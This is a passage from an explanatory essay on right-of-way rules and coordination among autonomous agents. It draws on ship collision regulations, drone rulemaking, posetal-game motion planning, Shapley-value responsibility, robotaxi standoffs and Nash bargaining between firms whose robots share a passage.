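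Many pilots object, and they have some strong arguments based on the principles in the previous section. Only the crewed aircraft has people on board, so protecting the vulnerable would put the duty to yield on the drone. A pilot may also be unable to see a small drone in time to avoid it. A balloon can hardly steer and now has priority over almost all other aircraft, but it would have to yield to a delivery drone unless it carried a transmitter. If a drone can detect only broadcasts, it cannot perform a backup duty towards an aircraft that is not broadcasting, so neither acts when the pilot fails to see the drone.

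The FAA received about 3,100 substantive comments, and more than half addressed right of way (DroneXL, 2026). In January 2026, the agency reopened comments for two weeks to ask about broadcasting equipment and the right-of-way rules (Ambrose, *Rulemaking Watch*). According to Ryan, a later government audit found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

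The FAA sent its final Part 108 rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. Harrison (2026) noted in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* that the rule's contents were not yet public, so the agency may have changed the right-of-way terms. The legal deadline for issuing the rule is 7 December 2026, and the review was still under way on 3 December.

### How these rules go wrong

The simplest failure is that both agents yield. Two robots that both stop at the passage are at least safe, but two ships that both slow down may still collide. Suppose the ferry and the tanker each slow to half speed 12 minutes before the collision, to let the other go first. Their bearings stay the same, and they collide after 24 minutes instead of 12. This is why the stand-on vessel must hold its speed as well as its course.

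Agents may also disagree about their roles. Suppose a fast ship approaches a slower one from behind and to the right, close to the boundary between overtaking and crossing. The fast ship's software measures an angle of 112 degrees from the slow ship's bow, classifies the encounter as a crossing and stands on. The slow ship's software measures 113 degrees, classifies the encounter as overtaking and also stands on. Under Rule 13, a crew in doubt must assume that it is overtaking, but this helps only if the software accounts for its measurement error. If the error could be two degrees, the fast ship's software should treat any angle from 110.5 degrees as overtaking.

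Conflicting instructions can have the same effect. Over southern Germany in 2002, the crew of a Russian airliner received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the crew of a cargo jet received one to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of these instructions, told the airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller while the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

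The backup duty can also begin too late, even when each agent meets its own specification. Suppose the ferry's software recognises an encounter six minutes before a collision, waits one minute to confirm it and allows itself up to three more to turn. It may turn as late as two minutes before the collision, half a minute after the tanker's last chance to avoid it. If the ferry's software started counting 12 minutes before the collision instead, it would have to turn at least eight minutes before. A tanker that detected no turn by then would still have five and a half minutes to act.

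## Three or more agents and duties that contradict each other

Suppose a third ship joins the ferry and the tanker. The collision rules at sea cover ships two at a time, and most right-of-way rules on roads and in the air also deal with pairs. A crew that meets two ships has to apply the rules to each one separately, and it may not be able to fulfill both of the resulting duties.

### Three ships in a ring

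Three powered ships are heading for the same point at the same speed, on courses 120 degrees apart. Each crew sees one of the other ships 30 degrees to the right of the bow and the other 30 degrees to the left. Each ship must therefore give way to the ship on its right and hold its course and speed for the ship on its left. No ship can do both, so at least three of the six duties will go unmet whatever the crews do.

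The best answer is for all three ships to turn right. If each turns 30 degrees when it is 2 nautical miles from the meeting point, they pass around it in the same direction, like cars at a roundabout. They never come closer to each other than √3 × 2 × sin 30°, or about 1.7 nautical miles. But if one ship turns 30 degrees left instead, it heads straight for the ship on its left, which has turned right.

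The COLREGs' exception for immediate danger does not tell the crews which duty to drop, so all three have to make the same guess.

When drivers meet at a four-way junction and each must yield to the next, the result is only a deadlock, because they can all obey the rule by waiting. Ships in the same kind of ring have contradictory duties, because each must give way to one ship but also keep going because it has priority over another.

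### Which rules can produce a ring

Three agents form three pairs, and a rule can require either agent in a pair to yield, which gives eight combinations. Two of these are rings, in which each agent must yield to the next. If a coin toss decided who yields in each pair, 25% of three-agent encounters would contain a ring, as would 62.5% of four-agent encounters and 88% of five-agent encounters. Real rules don't assign duties at random, but these figures illustrate how quickly the risk can grow as agents are added.

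A rule that compares a single number for each agent, such as its arrival time or identity number, cannot produce a ring in which each agent must yield to the next. If A arrived before B and B arrived before C, then A arrived before C. A rule that makes each ship yield to the one on its right can produce a ring, because each ship can have the next one on its right all the way round.

Combining two sensible rules can recreate the ring, with each robot yielding to another. Suppose robots A, B and C reach a junction at 0, 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. The earlier robot goes first, but if two robots arrive within half a second of each other, they are tied and the one on the right goes first. B is on A's right and C is on B's right. A yields to B and B yields to C because both pairs are tied, while C yields to A because A arrived 0.8 seconds earlier.

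### Holding course for one ship and turning for another

Duties can also clash without a ring. A slow ship is heading north at 10 knots. A fast ship, one mile behind it and half a mile to its right, is overtaking at 20 knots, so the slow ship must hold its course and speed. A third ship is crossing from the right at 12 knots and will hit the slow ship in 24 minutes, so the slow ship must also give way, which usually means turning right.

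If the slow ship immediately turns 30 degrees right, it steers into the path of the fast one. Unless somebody acts again, the two ships will pass about 100 metres apart a little over five minutes later.

In this case, the slow ship can meet its duties one after the other. After nine minutes, the fast ship is half a mile ahead of it, and the slow ship can turn 30 degrees and pass behind the crossing ship with almost 0.9 miles to spare. But if the crossing ship were only eight minutes from a collision, the slow ship could not wait that long and would have to break one of its duties.

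In *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) use this kind of conflict to introduce a method for extending rules about pairs to whole groups. They note that many existing programs for autonomous ships rank giving way above holding course. ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system for aircraft, evaluates each pair of aircraft separately and combines the results using rules of thumb.

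### Ranking only what the law ranks

Programmers often weight competing duties and combine them into one score. A large enough gain on one duty can then make up for a failure on another, and changing a single weight can alter an agent's behaviour in ways that are hard to predict. Ranking every duty avoids these problems, but the law does not provide a complete ranking. The COLREGs put avoiding a collision above the rules for encounters, but do not rank giving way against holding course.

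Lercher and colleagues therefore use a partial order, a ranking that may leave some items uncompared. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for everything it does worse on, it does better on something more important.

In one example, two robots meet head-on in a narrow corridor. They must avoid a collision, keep a certain distance apart and stay inside a marked area. Passing too close or leaving the area is better than crashing. The law does not rank the distance rule against the area rule, so breaking one counts as no better than breaking the other.

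A regulator writes a ranking of legal concerns, called a guideline, once for all encounters. The guideline for the COLREGs has two levels, with collisions on top and the duties to give way and to hold course below, unranked against each other. In each encounter, the software gives each ship three measures for every other ship: how fast the two would collide, how badly the ship fails to give way, and how badly it fails to hold its course. With four ships, each has nine measures. A ship gets no extra credit for doing more than a rule requires.

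The result is a posetal game, named after the partially ordered set, or "poset". An outcome is legal if each ship breaks the law as little as it can, given what the others do. The legal outcomes are the Nash equilibria of a game in which each ship's preferences depend only on the law. In the ring of three, turning right together is one such equilibrium. A ship that held its course instead would keep one duty by breaking another, which is not an improvement under the law.

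### Why private goals cannot make an illegal outcome stable

Shipping companies also want to save time and fuel. Lercher and colleagues let each ship add these goals, ranked below all its legal duties. A ship may also rank duties that the law does not rank, or combine them into one score.

They prove that none of these additions can turn an illegal outcome into an equilibrium. If an outcome is illegal, at least one ship has another action that is better on legal grounds alone. Private goals can only settle comparisons that the law leaves open, so the ship still prefers that other action and the outcome is not an equilibrium.

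In a simulated ring of three powered ships, with 41 possible trajectories each, there were 102 legal equilibria. Once the ships also preferred short routes to their destinations, 17 remained. When one ship then prioritized giving way over holding course, the number fell to 11, and when another did the opposite, it fell to 6. The proof does not guarantee that any equilibrium will remain if ships keep adding preferences.

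Regulators can tighten the guideline in the same way. When Lercher and colleagues made one of the three ships a fishing vessel, there were 92 legal equilibria. Adding Rule 18's ranking of vessels reduced these to 50. In all 42 it removed, a powered ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel. If a new priority contradicts an old one, the method identifies the cycle of priorities that the regulator has to break.

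### Agreeing on one outcome

Even 17 equilibria are too many if each ship may act on a different one. Lercher and colleagues choose between them with a public score that ranks them first by collisions and then by the total breach of the other duties. A fixed public rule breaks any remaining ties. But to list the equilibria, a ship would need to know the other ships' goals, which their owners may want to keep secret. Lercher and colleagues offer two solutions to this problem.

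In belief play, each ship lists the outcomes that would be equilibria given its own real goals and a cautious guess about the others' goals. The most cautious guess is that the others' only goal is to follow the law. Every ship broadcasts its list, and the outcomes that appear on all the lists are exactly the real equilibria. No list leaves out a real equilibrium, because a cautious guess never assumes a preference that another ship lacks. Any outcome on every list is a real equilibrium, because each ship has checked it against its own real goals.

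The ships need to know one another's possible trajectories, but they do not announce their goals. Their lists of outcomes still reveal some of their preferences. Anyone can work out which outcomes are legal, so if a ship leaves one off its list, the others learn that it would have preferred to do something else. A dishonest ship could also leave out equilibria that it merely disliked.

The other method is repeated best response. The ships pass a joint plan around, and each replaces its own part with its best reply to the rest, until no ship can improve its own part. The ships need to share only the trajectories they currently plan to take. But the process may never end, and the result can depend on the starting plan. At the passage, if both robots start by planning to wait, the first to receive the plan changes to going and the other has to wait.

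Lercher and colleagues tested the framework on seven simulated encounters and compared the two methods on four of them. The last column is an average over 15 runs.

| Encounter | Ships | Duties broken in the chosen outcome | Messages with belief play | Messages with best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 2 | 0 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Crossing with a fishing vessel | 2 | 0 | Not compared | Not compared |
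| Ring of three | 3 | 3 | 159 | 11.4 |
| Ring with a fishing vessel | 3 | 1 | Not compared | Not compared |
| Crossing and overtaking | 3 | 2 | 22 | 11.4 |
| Four ships of different classes | 4 | 5 | 124 | 17.6 |
| Four powered ships | 4 | 2 | 271 | 16.8 |

Best response appears to need far fewer messages than belief play, but a single run produced a worse outcome in all four encounters. Running it from ten starting points matched belief play in three encounters and came close in the fourth. For crossing and overtaking, ten runs would take about 114 messages, compared with 22 for belief play.

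### Checking who broke the rules, and why

No ships collided in the seven chosen outcomes, but ships broke 13 duties, ten to hold course and three to give way. All 13 breaches were forced by Lercher and colleagues' definition, meaning that the ship could not have reduced the breach without doing worse on something that the law ranks above the broken duty or does not rank relative to it.

This is true by the definition of a legal equilibrium. If a ship could have reduced a breach by sacrificing only less important things, it would have had a better action, and the outcome would not have been an equilibrium. An investigator can still use the audit to identify which other duty prevented the ship from reducing the breach. But the audit considers only what one ship could have done differently alone, so a breach can count as forced even if two ships could have avoided it together.

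In four further tests, one ship ignored the law and headed straight for its destination at full speed while the others responded legally. An auditor who knew the public rules but not the ships' private goals could check whether that ship's action was a legal response to the others' actions. This check exposed the ship in three of the four tests.

In the fourth, the defector had priority over both other ships, so it could legally go straight ahead. It also went straight ahead in the outcome selected using the public score, so its defection changed nothing. In another encounter, however, a ship could use the same tactic to lead the others towards a legal outcome it preferred. Lercher and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this would require a different way of choosing between equilibria.

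All these results come from simulations in which each ship commits to a complete trajectory before the encounter begins. Real crews would revise their plans as they watched the other ships. Each simulated ship also chose from a short list of trajectories, as few as four in one case, and a longer list might include a way to keep a duty that looked impossible. The software checked every combination, nearly 165,000 in the largest encounter, and this number grows exponentially with the number of ships. The protocols also assume that every ship takes part, but an ordinary fishing boat would not.

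### Dividing the blame afterwards

An insurer may want to know who broke a rule and also how much each agent contributed to a crash. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Who is Responsible?*, propose a measure called the degree of responsibility. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

The calculation goes through the recorded movements one moment at a time. For each possible group of agents, it asks how likely a crash would have been if the group had acted as safely as possible at that moment while the others did what they really did. It assumes that everyone acts safely afterwards. Adding up these probabilities over all moments gives a total u(S) for each group S. Agent i's contribution is then

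φᵢ = the average of u(S with i) − u(S),

taken over every order in which the agents could join the group. Dividing each contribution by the sum of all contributions gives shares that add up to one.

One of their three examples, based on crash scenarios from the American road safety agency, involves three vehicles. A car makes a U-turn and collides with a motorcycle, while an SUV drives in the same lane as the motorcycle. At the decisive moment, a crash is certain if all three act as they did, but either the car or the motorcycle could prevent it by stopping. Whichever joins the group first lowers the probability of a crash from 1 to 0, and the other adds nothing. Each comes before the other in three of the six possible orders, so the car and the motorcycle get 0.5 each. The SUV never changes the probability, so it gets 0.

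Many people would put more of the blame on the driver making the U-turn. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out the law, social conventions and the type of vehicle. It measures who could have prevented the crash, not whose duty it was to prevent it. If B entered the passage after agreeing to wait, A would still get half the responsibility because A could have waited too. A's firm would have little reason to sign such an agreement if it had to pay half the bill whenever B broke it.

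The shares also depend on which actions the model includes for each agent. In another example, an SUV joins a highway and hits a truck. The SUV gets all the responsibility because the truck's only option in the model is to continue. If the truck could have braked in time, the two would have shared the responsibility equally.

The number of groups doubles with each extra agent. The two-vehicle examples took 3 seconds or less to compute, but the three-vehicle example took 88 seconds, even though the road had only eight possible positions. To save time, Niu and colleagues suggest first discarding agents that could not have made a crash less likely by acting alone. This shortcut would fail if the lorry and the car needed all their combined braking to avoid the crash. Neither could have prevented it alone, so the shortcut would discard both, whereas the full calculation would give them half each.

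### Standoffs between robotaxis

Groups of driverless cars from different companies are already getting stuck on public roads. 快科技 reported that the Waymo and the Zoox faced each other in the October standoff in Austin, and that human drivers would usually settle the matter with a glance or a gesture.

Another case occurred in the same city the following month. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports the account of Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that a Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and ended up facing the Cybercab, while a second Waymo came up behind. He posted photographs rather than a video, and one taken from inside shows the front Waymo stopped head-on and the Cybercab's screen still reading "Arriving soon".

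If Dowling's account is right, the front Waymo should have backed up under the principle that whoever creates a problem should solve it. Even if its software had allowed it, the Cybercab could not have backed up unless the Waymo behind it moved first. A rule based only on the two cars facing each other could have required the Cybercab to yield when it had no room to do so.

The images show where the cars stood, but not which car each program predicted would go first or whether remote staff were giving instructions. Neither report explains how its standoff ended. The images are also weak evidence of how common the problem is, because people rarely post videos of robotaxis passing each other smoothly. Opportunities for such standoffs are growing. Alvarez reports that the number of vehicles registered to Tesla's robotaxi service in Texas passed 1,000 in late October.

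Standoffs also happen between agents with the same owner. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes three Waymos that blocked a dead-end street on 6 December 2025. Waymo said two of them had touched at low speed while trying to turn around, according to The Auto Wire's *Waymo Robotaxis Get Into Standoff in San Francisco*. A Waymo employee came and cleared the street. If the cars had belonged to three companies, it would be less obvious who should send someone, or whether that person could move the other companies' cars.

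### Breaking a tie in a group

At the junction described earlier, robot A must yield to B, B to C and C to A. The robots have to form a queue, and any queue will break at least one of these duties. Three of the six possible queues break only one, and each of those three starts with a different robot. The robots therefore only need to choose who goes first, and can then follow the ordinary rules.

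A fixed order, such as lowest identity number first, is the simplest way to choose. It is quick and needs no negotiation, but the same robots keep having to yield, as at the passage.

It can also go wrong if the robots disagree about who is there. Suppose A has the lowest number and sees both others, but B has not noticed C. A goes because it has the lowest number in a ring of three. B also goes, because it detects only A, and A must yield to B when only the two of them are present. To prevent this, the robots could ignore who is on the right and use the identity numbers for every encounter. Any two robots would then agree on their order whether or not they had noticed a third, but human drivers at the junction would not know what to expect.

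Drawing lots spreads the waiting more evenly, even among robots that never meet again. Each robot could send the others an encrypted number from 0 to 2, and all three could then reveal their numbers. The remainder after dividing the sum by three picks the winner. If even one robot chooses its number at random and keeps it secret until the others have committed to theirs, nobody can predict the result. A robot that sees it is about to lose might refuse to reveal its number, so any robot that does this should go to the back of the queue. Drawing lots takes two rounds of messages, which may be too slow for vehicles a few seconds from a collision.

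The third option is a temporary coordinator, which could be one of the agents or a roadside controller. A coordinator can arrange movements that a queue cannot, such as having all three ships turn right together. In the November standoff, putting the Cybercab first in a queue would not have helped while it was boxed in. A coordinator could have told the rear Waymo to reverse, then told the Cybercab to do the same, and then let the front Waymo drive out of the wrong lane.

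But a coordinator that belongs to one company may favour that company's vehicles, and the other vehicles need a safe fallback if they lose contact partway through the plan. They can partly protect themselves by accepting only plans they have checked for safety, such as those on a list of certified contracts. If the coordinator is one of the agents, the agents must also choose which one, either by a fixed order or by drawing lots.

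## What agents with different principals would agree to

Robots from different firms will follow a queue, a lottery or a coordinator only if their firms accept it. Suppose nobody has imposed a rule at the passage, and the owners of A and B meet to negotiate one. Assume for now that both owners know a crossing is worth 6 to A's firm and 4 to B's.

### The feasible set and the disagreement point

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, reduced a negotiation to two pieces of information. The first is the feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs the two sides could reach by agreement. The second is the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they fail to agree.

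At the passage, the firms can bargain over r, the fraction of meetings in which A goes first. As with the traffic light, this gives them payoffs of 6r and 4(1 − r), so the best available outcomes lie on a straight line from (6, 0) to (0, 4). For a single meeting, r can be a probability, because Nash allowed a fair bargain to be a lottery over who gains. If the talks fail, the robots might return to the cautious rule and both wait, which puts the disagreement point at (0, 0).

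Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, so any party can cause disagreement by refusing. Kıbrıs adds that the theory can be used to predict what negotiators will agree on or to advise an arbitrator on what they should agree on.

### Three solutions

Nash listed properties that a reasonable bargain should have. In Kıbrıs's version there are four:

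- The firms leave nothing on the table, so neither could do better without the other doing worse.
- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- Changing the units in which one side measures its payoffs does not change the agreement.
- If some options disappear but the agreed one is still available, the firms stick with it.

Only one rule has all four properties. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

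(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B),

where u is what a side gets from the agreement and d is what it gets from disagreement. At the passage this product is 6r × 4(1 − r) = 24r(1 − r), which is highest at r = ½. The firms take equal turns, worth 3 to A's firm and 2 to B's.

A variant of the rule drops the second property and weights each side by its bargaining power. At the passage, A's share of the turns equals its weight, so a firm with two thirds of the power would get two turns out of three.

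The fourth property is the most controversial. Suppose the landlord lets A go first in at most 60% of meetings. Nash's rule still gives equal turns, because equal turns are within the limit. But the limit lowers the most A's firm could get from 6 to 3.6, and B's firm might reasonably say that this weakens A's claim.

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule under which each side's gain is the same proportion of the most it could have gained. Without the landlord's limit, the two sides could gain at most 6 and 4, so the rule gives r = ½, the same as Nash's. The limit lowers A's maximum to 3.6, so the condition becomes 6r/3.6 = 4(1 − r)/4. A then goes in only 37.5% of meetings, and the payoffs are 2.25 and 2.5.

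The egalitarian solution gives both firms the same gain and makes it as large as possible. Setting 6r = 4(1 − r) gives r = 0.4, so A goes in 40% of meetings and each firm gets 2.4. Unlike the other two solutions, this one requires comparing payoffs between firms. If B's firm measured payoffs in units half the size, its crossing would be worth 8 and A would go in 57% of meetings. The other two solutions would still give equal turns.

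In return, under the egalitarian solution, neither firm ever loses when the list of certified contracts they choose from grows. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, lifting the landlord's limit would cut the payoff of B's firm from 2.5 to 2, which would give that firm a reason to stop engineers from certifying new contracts that favour A.

Maximising the total always means sending A and does not depend on the disagreement point. It leaves B's firm with no more than it would get without an agreement.

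### Why the alternative to a deal matters so much

Nash assumed that neither side could affect the other without its consent. A shopkeeper and a customer who cannot agree on a price can walk away, but robots that share a passage can crash into each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) discusses a game with the same structure, in which two people can each claim a bottle of wine or leave it. The disagreement point in that game is the fight that follows if both claim the bottle.

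If the firms take a collision as their disagreement point, at (−20, −20), Nash's rule maximises

(6r + 20) × (24 − 4r).

This rises until r = 4/3, but r can't exceed 1, so A goes every time. The threat is equally bad for both firms, but it changes the bargain from equal turns to no turns for B.

This happens because Nash's rule compares percentage changes in the two firms' gains. An extra turn for A adds 6 to its firm's gain and takes 4 from the other's. A keeps getting turns as long as 6 is a larger percentage of its firm's gain than 4 is of the other's. If gains are measured from (0, 0), the percentages are equal when the gains are 3 and 2. If they are measured from a crash, both gains are between 20 and 26, and 6 is always the larger percentage. If the crossing were worth the same to both firms, they would take equal turns in either case.

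The disagreement point can also be worse for only one side. Suppose a deadlock delays B's deliveries so much that customers charge its firm 2, while a short wait for A to pass costs the firm nothing. The disagreement point is then (0, −2). The table gives the share of meetings in which A would go first under each rule. It adds a rule, equal sacrifice, under which both firms fall short of their best possible outcome by the same amount.

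| Rule | Both wait (0, 0) | Deadlock costs B's firm 2 (0, −2) | Collision (−20, −20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| Egalitarian | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Equal sacrifice | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Highest total | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under Nash's rule, the late charges cut the payoff of B's firm from 2 to 1, even though the firms reach a deal and nobody pays the charges. B's firm would therefore pay up to 1 per meeting for a delivery contract without them. A's firm gains 1.5 from the charges and would spend up to that much to keep them. Whatever the firms spend on this is wasted.

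*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) examines which bargaining rules waste the least. In its model, two sides claim the same land. Each side first divides its resources between guns and productive work, and then they split the land by a rule known in advance. More guns improve what a side could expect from a fight but leave it less to produce with. The guns can also represent less violent spending, such as legal fees.

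When the two sides were alike, both did best under equal sacrifice, next best under Kalai-Smorodinsky and worst under the egalitarian solution. The egalitarian solution gives a side that buys guns the whole benefit of its better threat, but both sides bear the cost because there is less to share. Equal sacrifice responds to threats only indirectly. Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of the main comparison because it was hard to analyse, though in simulations it behaved most like Kalai-Smorodinsky. A follow-up, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, finds that Nash's rule always leads to some spending on arms, while at least one of the other rules can avoid it if the gains from trade are large.

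These results favour rules that ignore threats, but not always the same rule. Anbarci and colleagues found no rule that was best for both sides when the sides were very different or the stakes were low. A and B have different stakes, so the ranking may not apply to them.

Esteban and Sákovics (2008) argue in *A Theory of Agreements in the Shadow of Conflict* that power affects how parties share the gains from agreement, as well as what each would get from fighting. If two siblings fought in court over 10 euros, lawyers would take 7, the stronger sibling would get 2 and the weaker 1. Nash's rule would give each sibling half of the 7 they save by settling, for totals of 5.5 and 4.5. Esteban and Sákovics argue that the siblings would instead agree on the first 2 and 1, then face the same unequal fight over the remaining 7, and so on, until the stronger had 6.67 and the weaker 3.33.

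### Paying for priority

Now suppose the firms can pay each other as well as trade turns, and B starts with the right to go first. Without a deal, B will use that right, so the disagreement point is (0, 4). A's crossing is worth 2 more than B's, so, as before, any price between 4 and 6 would benefit both firms. Nash found that when both sides value money in the same way, they should gain equally from the deal. To split the gain of 2 equally, A's firm pays 5, which leaves it with 1 and gives B's firm 5.

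If A starts with the right, no payment is needed. A goes in both cases, so the initial right affects only which firm ends up richer, as Coase argued.

| What happens without a deal | A's firm pays per meeting | A's firm ends with | B's firm ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| B always goes | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Equal turns | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Both wait | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both crash | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A always goes | 0 | 6 | 0 |

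If the firms can pay each other, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give the same result, because every unit one firm gives up goes to the other. A's firm no longer gains more by threatening a collision than by threatening a deadlock. But a threat still helps the firm it would hurt less. If B's firm would lose 2 in a deadlock, it would receive a payment of 2 instead of 3.

Firms that cannot exchange money may be able to barter. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Suppose A and B also meet at a second passage, where a crossing is worth 2 to A's firm and 5 to B's. Taking turns at both passages earns the firms 4 and 4.5 for each pair of meetings. If A always goes first at the first passage and B always goes first at the second, they earn 6 and 5.

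### Patience and the order of offers

The solutions above specify the outcome of a bargain but not the offers that lead to it. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) also derives a solution from a model of the negotiation itself. In the best-known model of this kind, published by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, two sides take turns proposing how to divide a gain until one accepts the other's proposal, and each round of delay makes the gain worth less to them.

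Suppose B has the right to go first, and the firms are dividing the gain of 2 from transferring it to A. After each round of delay, an agreement keeps a fraction δ_A of its value for A's firm and δ_B for B's. Let x be the share that A's firm keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share that B's firm keeps when it does. Each offers the other just enough to make rejection pointless:

1 − x = δ_B y and 1 − y = δ_A x.

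Solving these gives x = (1 − δ_B)/(1 − δ_A δ_B), and the other side accepts the first offer.

If both fractions are 0.9 and A's firm makes the first offer, A's firm keeps 53% of the gain and pays about 4.95. If B's firm is less patient, with a fraction of 0.8, the price falls to 4.57. If A's firm has the fraction of 0.8 and B's has 0.9, the price rises to 5.29. The faster the offers follow one another, the less it matters who goes first, and if the firms are equally patient, the price approaches 5.

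Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that such negotiations approach Nash's solution, whether the sides settle because they are impatient or because the talks might break down. The disagreement point has to be what the firms earn while they keep talking if they are worried about delay, and what they would get after a breakdown if they fear one.

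The bargaining procedure can matter even more than patience. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* points out that if one side can make a single claim and the other can only accept or refuse it, the first can take almost everything. If A's firm made the only offer, it would offer a little over 4 for the right to go first, while B's firm in the same position would ask for a little under 6.

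Fear of losing the deal also weakens a negotiator. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, a country that wants to join the European Union negotiates over the tariff it will charge on imports from the Union. The country wants a high tariff and the Union wants a low one. Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway between the extremes if both sides are indifferent to risk, but only a third of the way up if the country is risk-averse in the way Kıbrıs assumes. However, the risk of a breakdown can also push bargainers towards an equal split. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, bargainers choose how tough to be, and being tough risks a breakdown. Whoever has the bigger share has less reason to be tough because they lose more if talks fail.

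Last-minute bargaining therefore handles urgency poorly. A robot carrying medicine that a patient needs soon can't wait for a better offer, so it gets worse terms than a robot carrying empty boxes, even though it should go first under the urgency principle.

### What the firms may not trade

When A's firm buys a turn from B's, the firms switch from one allocation certified as safe to another. A deal that makes the passage less safe is not such a switch, even if both firms want it.

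In the example of the lorry and the car that had to supply 6 m/s² of braking between them, the lorry's owner could pay the car's owner to supply all 6, because the car is able to and the total stays the same. But the two owners should not be able to agree on a total of 5 to spare their brakes, because that would reduce protection. They should not be able to sell the backup duty either, since it also protects passengers and bystanders when the first agent fails.

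People at risk from the robots may have no say in the agreement. Suppose pedestrians also use the passage, and the firms could each earn 1 more per meeting by removing their robots' speed limit. The extra speed would injure a pedestrian once in every 1,000 meetings, and each injury would harm the victim by the equivalent of 5,000. Together, the firms would gain 2 per meeting, while pedestrians would lose an average of 5. Under every solution in this section, the firms would make the deal, because the feasible set contains only their payoffs.

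An early application of bargaining theory to ethics has the same limit. Braithwaite's *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955) works out how to arbitrate between a jazz trumpeter and a classical pianist who are neighbours and disturb each other's playing. A division of the evening that is fair to the two musicians could still be bad for a third neighbour who is trying to sleep.

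Making the firms pay for injuries would make them count pedestrians' losses when they bargain. If each firm expected to pay 2.5 per meeting in damages, neither would give up the speed limit to earn 1. This works only if investigators can trace injuries to the robots and the firms have enough money to pay. It also compensates people for injuries they never agreed to. The alternative is to forbid the deal. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes that morality sometimes prohibits a bargain that would benefit both sides, such as selling oneself into slavery. Calabresi and Melamed use the term "inalienable" for a right that its owner may not sell.

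For robots, it is probably most practical for a regulator, or the landlord at the passage, to decide which allocations are safe enough and let the firms bargain only over those. Pedestrians need a say in which allocations count as safe enough, and outsiders sometimes have a stake in the bargaining too. Suppose B's crossing is worth 4 to its firm and 3 to a patient who would get medicine sooner. A's firm can still buy B's turn for 5, even though the crossing is worth 7 in all.

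The regulator should also decide what happens if the firms fail to agree. Under Nash's rule, A's firm would get 6 per meeting if disagreement meant a crash, but only 3 if it meant both robots waited, so it might not give up the threat of a crash voluntarily. Esteban and Sákovics observe that even countries at war agree to limits, such as not bombing civilian targets. The firms have much less reason to keep a crash as a bargaining threat.

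### Agreeing on a rule in advance

Firms can often do better by bargaining before they know the details of each meeting. In the earlier example, A's crossing was worth 10 on half its trips and 2 on the rest, while B's was always worth 4. Suppose A's valuable trips fall on days when it carries hot lunches, and both firms can see which days those are. Suppose also that neither firm pays the other, and that both robots wait if the firms disagree.

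If the firms bargain separately each day, Nash's rule gives them equal turns every day, worth an average of 3 to A's firm and 2 to B's. If they apply the same rule to the whole year in advance, A goes first on lunch days and B on the others. A's firm then averages 5 and B's still averages 2. Under the egalitarian solution, bargaining in advance raises both firms' averages from 2.1 to 2.9. Both improvements come from trading turns on days when they are worth little for turns on days when they are worth more.

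Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, studied how the choice of a rule depends on whether people evaluate it before or after uncertainty is resolved. Maximising the total payoff gives the same plan in both cases, and *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* credits Myerson with proving that no other bargaining solution always does. Maximising the total still requires a common unit for the two firms' payoffs.

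Bargaining in advance can also make a rule that maximises total value more acceptable. Binmore (2007) argues that everyday fairness norms share the structure of John Rawls's original position, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Suppose firms across a city are choosing a rule for all their robots, and each expects to have the more valuable crossing at half its meetings. If one crossing is always worth 6 and the other 4, favouring the more valuable crossing gives each firm an average of 3 per meeting, compared with 2.5 from taking turns, so every firm has a reason to agree. A firm that knows its crossings will nearly always be worth less lacks that reason, and might ask for a payment or a guaranteed minimum number of turns.

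A general rule also saves the time spent negotiating. Starting from equal turns, the most A and B can gain by trading is 1 per meeting between them, so bargaining each time is pointless if they lose more than that to delay. In the model in *Repeated bargaining*, two sides also lose any new gains that arrive while they are in dispute. At the passage, other robots might be queuing behind the two that are negotiating. One public rule could also replace the 1,225 separate agreements that 50 firms using the passage would need to cover every pair.

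Bargaining case by case makes more sense when conflicts are rare, the stakes vary in ways no rule could anticipate, and there is plenty of time. The two firms that share a power line might negotiate a day ahead over who runs which job, because a failed negotiation would not put anyone in immediate danger.

The firms could also combine the two approaches by taking turns by default and letting either firm sell its turn before the robots come close enough to collide. On a lunch day, A's firm could buy B's turn for any price between 4 and 10. If the firms did not agree on a price in time, B would go first.

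## Whether AI agents reach such agreements and keep them

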